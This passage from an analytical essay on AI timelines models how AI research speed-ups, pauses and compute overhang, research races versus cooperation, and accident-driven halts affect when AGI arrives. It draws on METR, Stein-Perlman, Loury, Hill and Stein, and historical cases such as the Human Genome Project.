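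She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster. For example, if labour had to double every year to sustain the old pace, it would have to at least quadruple every year to sustain twice that pace. Hiring can't grow that fast, so AI would have to become more and more helpful just to maintain the current pace.

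A doubling today doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's comparison. Progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate if AI stopped becoming more useful to researchers. It would keep accelerating if each improvement in AI raised research output by more than the next improvement required. Cotra thinks continued acceleration is a real possibility, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

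METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### Putting the speed-up into the formula

The time to AGI on the smooth path is T = (D/(hb)) × ln(1 + b), where D is the research needed for AGI, h is human research per year, and b is AI's contribution at the end of the project as a multiple of human effort. METR's estimate can supply a value for b. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI now adds about 0.8 times the human contribution.

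Calculating b also requires knowing how much of the work is finished, which nobody knows. The table assumes half of it is finished, so help that grows in proportion to completed work will double by the end. It also assumes that AI gave no help during METR's baseline period, that AI always accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and that Anthropic's speed-up applies to the whole field. As before, D is 100 and h is 5, so AGI would take 20 years without AI help.

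| Progress compared with the old pace | AI's help now, as a multiple of human effort | Help at the end (b) | Years to AGI, from the start of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.24 | 0.48 | 16.3 |
| 1.4 times | 0.32 | 0.64 | 15.5 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 1.6 | 11.9 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 3.2 | 9.0 |

With METR's central estimate, feedback shortens the total time by about 40%. The share of work already completed is unknown, and it matters nearly as much as the speed-up. AGI takes 9 years if a quarter of the work is finished (b = 3.2) and 13.9 years if four-fifths is finished (b = 1).

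Using the staff's 12-fold figure here would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that every unit of effort produces the same amount of progress, whereas extra labour at Anthropic has to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. The speed of overall progress already reflects that limit. With the 12-fold figure, AI's help would be 11 times the human contribution, so b would be 22 and AGI would take less than three years.

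The assumption that the whole field gets the same speed-up is probably too generous, because Anthropic keeps its best models and methods to itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly because they avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Suppose, as an extreme case, that four equal laboratories contribute to the same total and only one has AI help worth 0.8 times its human effort. The average across the four is then 0.2, b is 0.4, and AGI takes 16.8 years. If that laboratory shared its tools and the other three gained as much from them, AGI would take 11.9 years.

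## If development is held back, is the lost time made up later?

If developers stop training larger AI systems for a year, chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, developers can use a year's worth of new chips and ideas all at once. Forecasters call a stock of unused chips, data or ideas an overhang, and many worry that it would cause a sudden jump in capability. If the jump made up all the lost time, a pause wouldn't delay AGI, but it would make progress less smooth.

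In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman measures overhang by how much leading laboratories could quickly scale up training compute if they wanted to and were allowed to. But overhang leads to a jump only if somebody suddenly lifts the restriction or finds a way around it, so a permanent limit that nobody can evade would prevent one.

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens when a restriction ends. In one, laboratories return to an underlying curve of possible progress, as if they had never stopped. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything afterwards by a year. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. The answer depends partly on how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, chips matter most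 and laboratories could catch up quickly, but if it would have been much worse, laboratories also need the ideas and experience that come from building the models in between.

### A one-year freeze

Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Governments then freeze the size of training runs for a year. Companies keep buying chips, and research on algorithms continues at half speed, making them √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient.

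By the end of the year, effective compute has grown 1.7-fold instead of 15-fold, which puts developers 9.6 months behind. When the freeze ends, they start using all the chips they have accumulated, so training compute jumps fivefold and effective compute reaches about 8.7 times its original level. That is still short by a factor of √3, which normally takes (ln √3)/(ln 15) years, or about 2.4 months, to make up. Developers therefore stay 2.4 months behind where they would have been. If they couldn't catch up on training compute and resumed at the old rate, they would stay 9.6 months behind.

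The delay after catch-up depends on which inputs keep growing:

| During the freeze year | Delay after catch-up |
|---|---|
| Chip supply and algorithms both grow as usual | None |
| Chip supply grows as usual, algorithms at half speed | 2.4 months |
| Chip supply grows as usual, algorithms stop improving | 4.9 months |
| Chip supply and algorithms both grow at half speed | 6 months |
| Chip supply stops growing, algorithms improve as usual | 7.1 months |
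| Everything stops | 12 months |

Some milestones would arrive much later than the table suggests. In the 2.4-month case, a system that developers would have built six months into the freeze has to wait until the freeze ends. Everything they would have reached between 2.4 and 9.6 months then becomes possible at once. The example also ignores the time it takes to train a model.

Catch-up can shorten the delay from a pause, but AI would arrive earlier than it would have without the pause only if the pause made some input grow faster than it otherwise would. If laboratories responded to the freeze by moving staff to algorithms and improved them fourfold instead of threefold, they would end up about 1.3 months ahead. Stein-Perlman finds this implausible because laboratories already have an incentive to improve algorithms as fast as they can. Some improvements also become possible or worthwhile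 only with larger models.

### What do chips, algorithms and investment contribute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms provide about 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is slightly below the half to two-thirds that Cotra used in her estimates.

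Growth in training compute comes from higher spending and cheaper computing. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. Spending on training then has to grow about 3.6-fold in a year for training compute to grow fivefold. If algorithms also improve threefold that year, as in the freeze example, spending would account for 47% of the growth in effective compute, cheaper computing for 12% and algorithms for 41%.

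These shares understate the importance of chips, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms A improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computing power available for experiments. A higher λ means extra computing power helps more, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that of E. If all computing power grows at half its usual rate, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves as well, and so does the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

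In this model, a freeze on only the largest training runs could have little effect on algorithmic progress, since companies could use their spare chips for experiments. A halt to all growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress as well, so the delay would fall between the 7.1 and 12 months in the table.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for how efficiently each language model used its training compute raised this to 95%.

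This is decent evidence that training compute predicts time horizons, though it comes from only two model families. It doesn't test the assumption that computing power is the only input to better algorithms. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AIs doing research speed up their own improvement without more chips. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that labour matters too. An appendix to the paper adds human labour to the model. Slower growth in computing power then has a smaller effect, unless labour growth slows too.

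The authors also applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the projected spending it would reach that level in 2033. If the standard is 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. They assumed that computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate, so slower growth in spending causes the whole delay.

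Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts slower growth, because bigger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before committing more money. Long lead times would make it harder to catch up after a pause, because companies that had stopped building data centres would have nowhere to put extra chips.

### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

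AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. None fully matched this pattern.

Among technologies held back for non-technical reasons, the land speed record came closest to making up the lost time. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A new record came in 1947, but significant progress didn't resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend, before another pause. Optical cables did return to their old trend after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables needed three simultaneous changes to work.

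One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the historical search. Stein-Perlman also doubts that any great historical analogue exists, so the lack of examples may be partly due to a lack of suitable cases.

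But chips might not keep improving at the same rate. AI Impacts points out that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, chips designed for AI. If AI companies stopped buying, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve their products. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, make up almost none of the market for jet engines.

A pause could also drive away investors and researchers, who are often attracted by the promise of rapid progress. Investors might come back quickly, but people who have changed careers would take longer to replace. In the freeze example, suppose a dollar still buys 40% more computing power by the end of the year but spending stops growing. If algorithms improve at half their usual speed, developers end up 8.1 months behind instead of 2.4. AI Impacts adds that governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent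 rules, in which case developers may never be able to use everything they have accumulated.

Stein-Perlman thinks a full catch-up after a pause is even less realistic than it first appears, partly because laboratories would lose experience. He argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause also means less revenue, less data from users and less help from AI in research.

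In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) also doubts that delays have to be short. She argues that regulation and public disapproval often slow technologies by much more than the couple of years that some people expect from even a huge effort. An idea can also go unused without being banned. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

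### The case for moving early

If pausing builds up an overhang, moving quickly might prevent one. OpenAI's leadership once held this view. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument in more detail, though its authors had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and weren't fully convinced by the argument.

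On this argument, a sudden fall in the cost of computing or surge in investment could cause a jump in AI development later. Coordinating a slowdown would also be easier early, while there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and mostly concerned about AI risk. The authors concede that a long wait followed by a gradual takeoff would be better still, if it were possible. The case for moving early therefore depends on the claim that waiting makes a gradual takeoff less likely.

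Grace considers a scenario in which moving early doesn't change the date of AGI. If the money available for hardware follows a fixed path, spending more of it now leaves less room for growth later. The world then gets more time with fairly advanced systems before AGI arrives. Grace finds this plausible but thinks it could easily be wrong.

The main weakness of this argument is that early spending can increase the resources available later. If AI companies buy every available chip, manufacturers have a reason to build more factories, which gives developers more chips later. Better AI also earns revenue and attracts investors and researchers, as Stein-Perlman notes in his discussion of pauses. Moving early could therefore speed up later progress too, and developers might reach AGI sooner without getting a more gradual takeoff.

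One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argued that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can bring AGI closer but can't simply choose a slow takeoff. If that is right, they may be giving up time now and getting nothing in return.

Another argument is that time with advanced systems is more valuable than time before them, because researchers can test safety methods on those systems and governments can respond to real problems. In the 2.4-month example, developers gain about 9.6 months with systems near today's level but lose about seven months with better ones. The freeze therefore reduces safety overall if a month with better systems is worth more than about 1.3 months with current ones. One commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue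 the goals people intend.

But this doesn't necessarily favour moving faster now. Grace notes that if developers can slow down only by a limited amount, it may be better to save that slowdown for when systems are more advanced. Developers could do this without speeding up today.

The size of any jump also depends on how a restriction ends. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith lists overhang as one way restraint could backfire, but he thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by a return to the old race. He prefers limits that apply at each new level of capability and let developers continue once they meet safety standards. Under such limits, developers would use their accumulated chips in stages.

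Carlsmith also thinks limits on algorithm research would be hard to verify, and sees computing power as a more promising target. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could leave algorithms improving almost as usual, so much of the lost time might be made up after the agreement ended. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof suggests instead limiting the computing power that companies use for their own research. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that better algorithms depend on experiments, this limit would slow progress in algorithms too.

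OpenAI's leaders put more emphasis on coordination later in 2023, when Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most capable systems improve each year. Such a limit could itself create an overhang. If it let training compute double each year while the supply of chips grew fivefold, then after two years developers could train with 6.25 times as much compute as the limit allowed. If the agreement then collapsed, they could make about eight months of normal progress at once. Stein-Perlman therefore recommends planning for what comes after a limit, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests.

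## Does competition speed research up or waste effort?

Laboratories that share their work can avoid repeating each other's experiments, but they may have less reason to work hard. Economists have studied this trade-off since the late 1970s with models of research races, in which several firms compete to make the same discovery first.

In the simplest model, each of n laboratories succeeds independently at the same yearly rate r, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nr) years. At a rate of 10% a year, the average wait is 10 years with one laboratory, 5 with two, and 2.5 with four.

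If two such rivals merge and sharing raises their combined rate from 20% to 25% a year, the expected wait falls from 5 years to 4. But without a rival, the joint effort might also spend less. If it halves its spending and its rate also halves, to 12.5%, the expected wait rises to 8 years.

More generally, suppose sharing makes each dollar s times as productive, and rivals spend e times as much in total as a joint effort would. The joint effort finishes sooner only if s is greater than e. In the example, s is 1.25 and e is 2, so the joint effort does not finish sooner.

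Sharing can more easily make up for a smaller budget if the last dollars of spending achieve little. If the success rate rises with the square root of spending, halving the budget cuts the rate by only 29%. The joint effort then takes 5.7 years, and sharing needs to raise productivity by only about 41% to match the rivals.

### How much extra effort does a race produce?

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled how much rival firms choose to spend on research. Each firm spends a sum x at the start, which determines its yearly success rate r, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize W. If its rivals' combined success rate is a and the yearly discount rate is d, the firm's expected profit is Wr/(a + r + d) − x. The firm raises x until another dollar would add less than a dollar to the first term.

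Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the discount rate is 5%, and the success rate is 5% times the square root of spending in millions. A firm that spends $4 million then has a rate of 10% a year, and one that spends $16 million has a rate of 20%. Solving for the amount that each firm would choose gives these results:

| Number of firms | Spending per firm ($ million) | Total spending ($ million) | Expected wait (years) | Value of the discovery minus spending ($ million) |
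|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 2.9 | 63 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 35.5 | 1.7 | 57 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 1.1 | 53 |

Adding a second firm cuts the wait for a discovery by more than half. As more rivals join, each firm spends less, but total spending still rises and the discovery comes sooner. Loury shows that more rivals always bring the discovery sooner, provided that when one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only slightly.

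If someone ran the two laboratories jointly to maximize value after costs, each would spend $4 million and the discovery would take 5 years. The value after costs would be $72 million, compared with $63 million in the race. Joint control would cut the combined success rate from 35% to 20%, so sharing would have to make the laboratories about 1.75 times as productive to match the race's success rate.

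Competition in Loury's model wastes money but never delays the discovery. Each firm overspends because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning. Too many firms also enter, because each considers only whether it can make a profit.

Whether the extra spending is wasteful also depends on what the discovery is worth to everyone else. A review by Gilbert cites evidence that society usually gets a higher return on research and development than the firm that pays for it does. In the two-firm example, racing leads to the right amount of spending if the discovery is worth about $450 million to society, or 4.5 times the prize.

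Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption by having firms pay for research as they go and stop once somebody wins. In their model, more rivals make each firm spend more. This makes sense because a firm that pays at the start loses the whole sum if a rival wins quickly, while one that pays as it goes loses much less. Reinganum (1982) then allowed firms to plan spending that changes over time, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) explain in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their own model adds a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

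### When rivals repeat each other's work

In Loury's model, firms never duplicate each other's work. Their chances of success are independent, so a second firm always adds to the combined rate of success. But real rivals often try the same ideas. If two laboratories each have a success rate of 10% a year, and half of each one's attempts repeat the other's, their combined rate is 15% instead of 20%, and the average wait is 6.7 years instead of 5. A joint effort could avoid the overlap and bring the wait back to 5 years with the same spending.

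Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, point out that in these early models, past spending also has no effect on the chance of success today, so nobody can build up a lead. Duplication wastes far more effort if a discovery requires a fixed amount of accumulated work. With the earlier figures, AGI needs 100 units of work, and one laboratory does 5 units a year. Two laboratories working in complete secrecy would take 20 years, the same as one working alone, but only 10 if they shared everything.

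Most rivals are somewhere in between, because some of what each laboratory learns reaches the other. Suppose each can use a share c of its rival's work, and so advances by 5(1 + c) units a year. If c is 0.2, racing takes 16.7 years, and cooperating laboratories could cut their effort by up to 40% before losing their advantage. If c is 0.8, racing takes 11.1 years, and they could cut it by only 10%. Cooperation therefore saves the most time in secretive fields, and even a small loss of effort could cancel the benefit where ideas already spread quickly.

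### Racing towards the wrong project

A race can also draw firms towards easy projects at the expense of more valuable ones, as *The Direction of Innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows. Suppose a laboratory can work on either a quick product worth $40 million, with a success rate of 40% a year, or a better one worth $60 million, with a rate of 10%. With no rivals and a 5% discount rate, the laboratory chooses the better product, because its expected value is $40 million, compared with about $36 million for the quick one.

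Now the laboratory has an identical rival, and whichever is first to finish either product takes the whole market. If the rival works on the better product, the laboratory's expected value is $29 million from the quick product and $24 million from the better one. If the rival works on the quick product, the gap is wider, at $19 million and $11 million. Both laboratories therefore choose the quick product, although they would get more in total if both chose the better one.

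The two laboratories finish the quick product after an average of 1.25 years. If they then turn to the better one, it arrives after 6.25 years instead of the 5 it would have taken had both started with it. The quick product could make up the lost time if it sped up research on the better one by a third. Useful early AI systems might well do this, so a race towards quick AI products could cause less delay than a similar race in another field.

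Races can also draw too many people to the same problem. Hill and Stein cite Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) for the argument that researchers crowd into promising areas because each ignores how joining reduces the others' chances. The most popular discovery then comes sooner, but other discoveries that the field may need are delayed.

### Do rival scientists work faster?

Hill and Stein tested whether competition makes scientists rush, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive records when most teams collected their data and when they deposited the finished structure. It also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. The main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein.

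The researchers used each protein's characteristics to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with less promising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were about 60% more likely to involve a race, in which a second team deposited the same structure before the archive released the first team's. A structure typically took 1.8 years to finish, and teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner than the less promising ones. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

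Promising proteins might be harder to work on, but controlling for the protein's size and complexity reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%. The paper also compares ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race for credit.

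The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less. Using these groups as the comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made ordinary laboratories finish promising structures more than four months, or about 20%, faster and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the quality estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

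The same researchers also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined having a project with preliminary results. Each was randomly told either that a rival was probably working on it or that nobody else was. Those told about a rival expected to finish in 11 months rather than 17, and planned slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in other fields gave similar answers about speed in a survey with 8,237 responses. The question was hypothetical, but the answers support the finding that rivalry makes people work faster.

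Some of that speed comes from leaving work unfinished. In Hill and Stein's example, a biologist could spend a year producing a good structure or six months producing a worse one. If she rushes, the next researcher has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch, which takes another year. The field gets its first structure six months sooner, but the good one arrives after 18 months of work instead of 12.

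This matters for drug design, which needs detailed structures. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too coarse by one proposed standard. Later work eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap on promising proteins. But improved structures came an average of 3.1 years later, much longer than the four months that competition saved. Not all of that delay is due to racing, because scientists also return to a protein for other reasons. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

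The structural genomics groups were also faster overall. They took 0.6 years on average to go from collecting data to depositing a structure, while ordinary laboratories took 1.7. This was partly because the genomics groups studied simpler proteins and rarely wrote papers, whereas ordinary laboratories usually held back a structure until a draft was ready. Competition for credit made laboratories hurry, but it also gave them a reason to keep finished data to themselves for a while.

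Competition can speed up research even when the loser gets part of the reward. Hill and Stein (2025) found in a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. If the runner-up in Loury's model gets 79% of the winner's reward, each of the two firms in the earlier example spends about $5.4 million, compared with $12.3 million when the winner takes everything, and the expected wait rises from 2.9 years to 4.3. A smaller penalty for losing reduces waste but slows the race.

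### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project is probably the best-known case of a rival speeding up a cooperative programme. The publicly funded project began in 1990 and planned to finish sequencing human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would do so within three years. The public project then moved its target up to 2003 and planned to release a draft before that, giving up its aim of releasing only a near-perfect sequence. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003.

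Williams (2010) reports in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that many observers credited Celera's arrival with speeding up the public Human Genome Project. The project finished about two years ahead of its original target, although sequencing might have become faster without a rival. The direct race produced only the draft, and the public project went on to produce the complete sequence. Throughout the race, the public project published its data within 24 hours.

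Williams studied what happened to research on the genes that Celera sequenced first. Celera let academic researchers use its data but charged companies substantial fees, and companies needed a licence to sell anything based on it. The restrictions on each gene lasted until the public project sequenced it again, at most two years later. They applied to 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known at the time of the study.

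By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications on their links to diseases and other traits, while other genes sequenced in the same year as Celera's had 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less valuable to begin with, so Williams tested whether research on a gene increased after its restrictions ended, and whether genes with longer restrictions had less research afterwards. Among Celera's genes, earlier signs of a gene's value didn't predict when the public project would sequence it again, so these comparisons are less likely to reflect differences in value. The results suggest that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Williams also cites research by Murray and colleagues that found a similar effect when DuPont's restrictions on using genetically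 engineered mice ended.

Celera's restrictions covered only about 6% of genes. If they reduced later work on those genes by 25%, and all genes would otherwise have received equal attention, they reduced total later work by about 1.5%. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of finishing the genome even a year sooner. Williams doesn't judge whether Celera's entry was beneficial overall, but notes that it could have been if it sped up the sequencing.

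Celera's restrictions did little harm, partly because the public project sequenced the same genes again. This repetition was wasteful in a narrow sense, but it ended the restrictions within two years. The race worked well because the public project shared everything. If only Celera had been sequencing the genome, the restrictions could have covered far more genes for much longer.

### What happens when companies cooperate?

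In 1987, 14 leading American semiconductor companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, with $100 million a year from the government. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) uses financial data on American semiconductor firms to estimate how membership affected research spending. Their working paper, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, sets out two hypotheses. SEMATECH might have committed members to spend more on research that also benefits other firms, or it might have let them share results and spend less on repeating each other's work.

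Members spent less, which fits the sharing hypothesis. But *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the evidence, describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. The reduction also doesn't show whether chips improved faster. If members cut spending by 10%, sharing would have to make each remaining dollar about 11% more productive just to keep research at the same pace. One would expect spending to fall whether the consortium eliminated waste or let its members put less effort into research.

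A nineteenth-century case gives some reason to worry that weaker competition slows research. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, studied the Sewing Machine Combination, which pooled its members' patents from 1856 to 1877. During those years, members took out fewer new patents, and sewing machine speed, in stitches per minute, improved more slowly. Innovation picked up again after the pool ended. Patent counts can mislead, because firms in a pool may have less reason to patent what they invent, but machine speed measures progress directly.

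This is evidence against one kind of cooperation. The pool gave its members access to existing inventions but did not set up a joint laboratory or divide new research among them. It therefore weakened the incentive to invent without doing much to make inventors more productive. An agreement that shared experiments, failures and research tools would be more likely to make s greater than e.

None of these four cases directly compares how long a racing field and a cooperating one would take to reach the same difficult goal. Hill and Stein's study comes closest on speed, but each project it covers is small and uses well-established methods. The evidence that rivalry makes people work faster is fairly strong, but there is less evidence on how much sharing would raise productivity.

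### How much of this applies to AI?

AI development has no obvious finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that it may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. A company that loses one round can therefore keep its staff, chips and knowledge for the next. It loses less than it would in Loury's model, but companies can never stop spending.

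Askell and colleagues also note that late entrants can benefit from the leader's research, and that this advantage may outweigh the benefits of being first. Fast copying makes a race less wasteful, because rivals don't have to rediscover everything, so cooperation saves less time. But it also reduces the reward for being first, and with it the extra effort that competition produces. If copying became fast enough, each company might prefer to let others pay for expensive research, and cooperation could then raise spending by sharing the cost.

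Rivals may copy a published method quickly, but internal research tools may stay private for much longer. In the earlier example, only one of four equal laboratories has strong AI help with research. If it shared its tools, all four could in return cut their human effort by up to about 29% and still reach AGI no later.

Duplicated work is expensive in advanced AI development because computing power is the main cost. Two rivals that train similar models or run the same failed experiment tie up chips that they could have used for something new. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, computing power is the only input to progress, so doubling a laboratory's computing power eventually puts it ahead by the time computing power normally takes to double, which is about five months if it grows fivefold a year. Two equal laboratories would therefore gain about five months by pooling their chips, and four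 would gain about ten.

These gains happen only once, while slower investment adds to the delay every year. If pooling reduced the yearly growth in computing power from fivefold to fourfold, two laboratories would lose their five-month gain after about three years. If growth fell to threefold, they would lose it in less than a year and a half. This calculation leaves out the continuing benefit of sharing ideas and assumes that the laboratories' chips had been doing entirely duplicate work. Even so, it shows why cooperation is more likely to bring AGI sooner when only a few years remain, or when it doesn't discourage investors much.

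Rivalry can also raise spending on AI without increasing research by the same amount. If factories can make only a fixed number of chips this year, companies bidding against each other raise the price without adding computing power. Askell and colleagues list early access to scarce hardware among the possible advantages of moving first, so companies have a reason to bid aggressively. Rivalry increases the supply only over several years, as manufacturers build more factories. The spending ratio e should therefore measure chips and skilled people instead of dollars.

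Hill and Stein's findings on quality apply to AI only if rushed work is hard to repair. They contrast their protein biologist with a naturalist who publishes a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700. Another researcher can add the missing species without redoing the first 350, so publishing early does little harm. Much AI development resembles the bird survey, because a company can release a model and keep improving it. A large training run with badly chosen data is more like a poor protein crystal, because fixing it may require another run on the same scarce chips.

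## When do accidents make racing the slower route?

A laboratory can redo a bad training run in months, but if rushed work causes an accident, a resulting ban or funding collapse can delay every laboratory for years. Whether racing is still faster depends on how often such setbacks happen, how long they last and how much the field has to slow down to prevent them.

Suppose a technology needs T years of work at racing speed. Let h now be the average number of accidents racers have per year of work, each of which halts the whole field for L years. Racers have hT accidents on average, so they need T(1 + hL) years in total. A cautious programme that works at a fraction s of racing speed and averages c accidents per year of work needs T/s years of work, or (T/s)(1 + cL) years including halts.

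Suppose racers need 10 years of work (T = 10) and have 0.2 accidents a year (h = 0.2), for an average of two accidents. A cautious programme that works at 80% of their speed (s = 0.8) and has 0.05 accidents a year (c = 0.05) needs 12.5 years of work and averages 0.625 accidents. If each accident halts work for three years, racing is slower, taking 16 years in total compared with 14.4 for the cautious programme. If each halt lasts only five weeks, or about 0.1 years, racing takes 10.2 years and the cautious programme about 12.6.

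Caution adds 2.5 years of work in this example and prevents 1.375 accidents, so the two routes take equally long if each halt lasts 2.5/1.375 years, or about 1.8. In general, caution is faster if L is greater than (1 − s)/(sh − c). This break-even point doesn't depend on T, the length of the project. If c is at least as large as sh, the cautious programme works for so much longer that it has at least as many accidents as the race, and it can never be faster.

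The table gives the break-even halt when racers have one accident every five years of work:

| Speed the cautious programme keeps | Caution halves the accident rate | Caution cuts it by three-quarters | Caution prevents every accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.56 years | 0.36 years | 0.26 years |
| 90% | 1.25 years | 0.77 years | 0.56 years |
| 80% | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.25 years |
| 70% | 7.5 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
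| 50% | Never | 10 years | 5 years |

These figures are averages. If accidents occur independently, racers have a 14% chance of finishing ten years of work without one. Even with three-year halts, the race finishes before the cautious programme about 30% of the time.

### What the formula assumes

In the formula, every halt covers the whole field. If laboratories' contributions add together, an accident that stops half the field for a year delays progress by only half a year. The break-even halt in the main example then doubles to about 3.6 years.

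L should also count only time that developers never make up. In the earlier example, a one-year freeze left developers 2.4 months behind if chip supply kept growing and algorithms improved at half speed. At that rate, a halt would have to last about nine years to set the field back 1.8 years. But chip makers are unlikely to keep expanding for nine years without customers, so the permanent delay is probably a larger fraction of a long halt than of a short one.

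Caution also has to prevent accidents, and c is the hardest number to estimate. It is low if most accidents come from skipped checks, but close to h if most come from dangers nobody thought to check for. In the second case, careful developers lose speed and prevent few accidents.

Finally, the formula leaves out learning from accidents. Suppose each accident leads to fixes that halve the accident rate from then on, for racers and cautious developers alike. Racers then have about 1.3 accidents instead of two, and the cautious programme has 0.54 instead of 0.625. Racers benefit more because they have more accidents to learn from. The break-even halt rises from 1.8 years to 3.1, so with three-year halts the two routes take almost the same time.

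### Disasters that end the project

Some disasters would stop a field permanently, and no value of L can represent them. If there is any chance of a permanent halt, the average time to completion is infinite on both routes. It makes more sense to compare each route's chance of succeeding, and then how long each takes when it succeeds.

Suppose racing carries a 2% risk of permanent disaster per year of work and caution carries 1%. Racers have about an 82% chance of finishing their 10 years of work without a disaster, and the cautious programme has about an 88% chance of finishing its 12.5. Racing is quicker when it succeeds but less likely to succeed. Because the cautious programme takes 25% longer, it has to cut the yearly risk by more than a fifth to be safer overall.

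Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell use this kind of exposure to argue for faster growth. Their 2024 paper *Existential Risk and Growth* models an economy in which new technology raises consumption but can also create or reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. They give two reasons why faster growth typically lowers the total risk, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

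Faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% risk a year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 39%. If the world gets through it in 25 years, the total falls to about 22%. Going twice as fast is safer as long as it less than doubles the yearly risk.

Second, richer people are more willing to pay for safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. With good policy, risk therefore rises at first and then falls as technology advances. The safer period arrives sooner when growth is faster.

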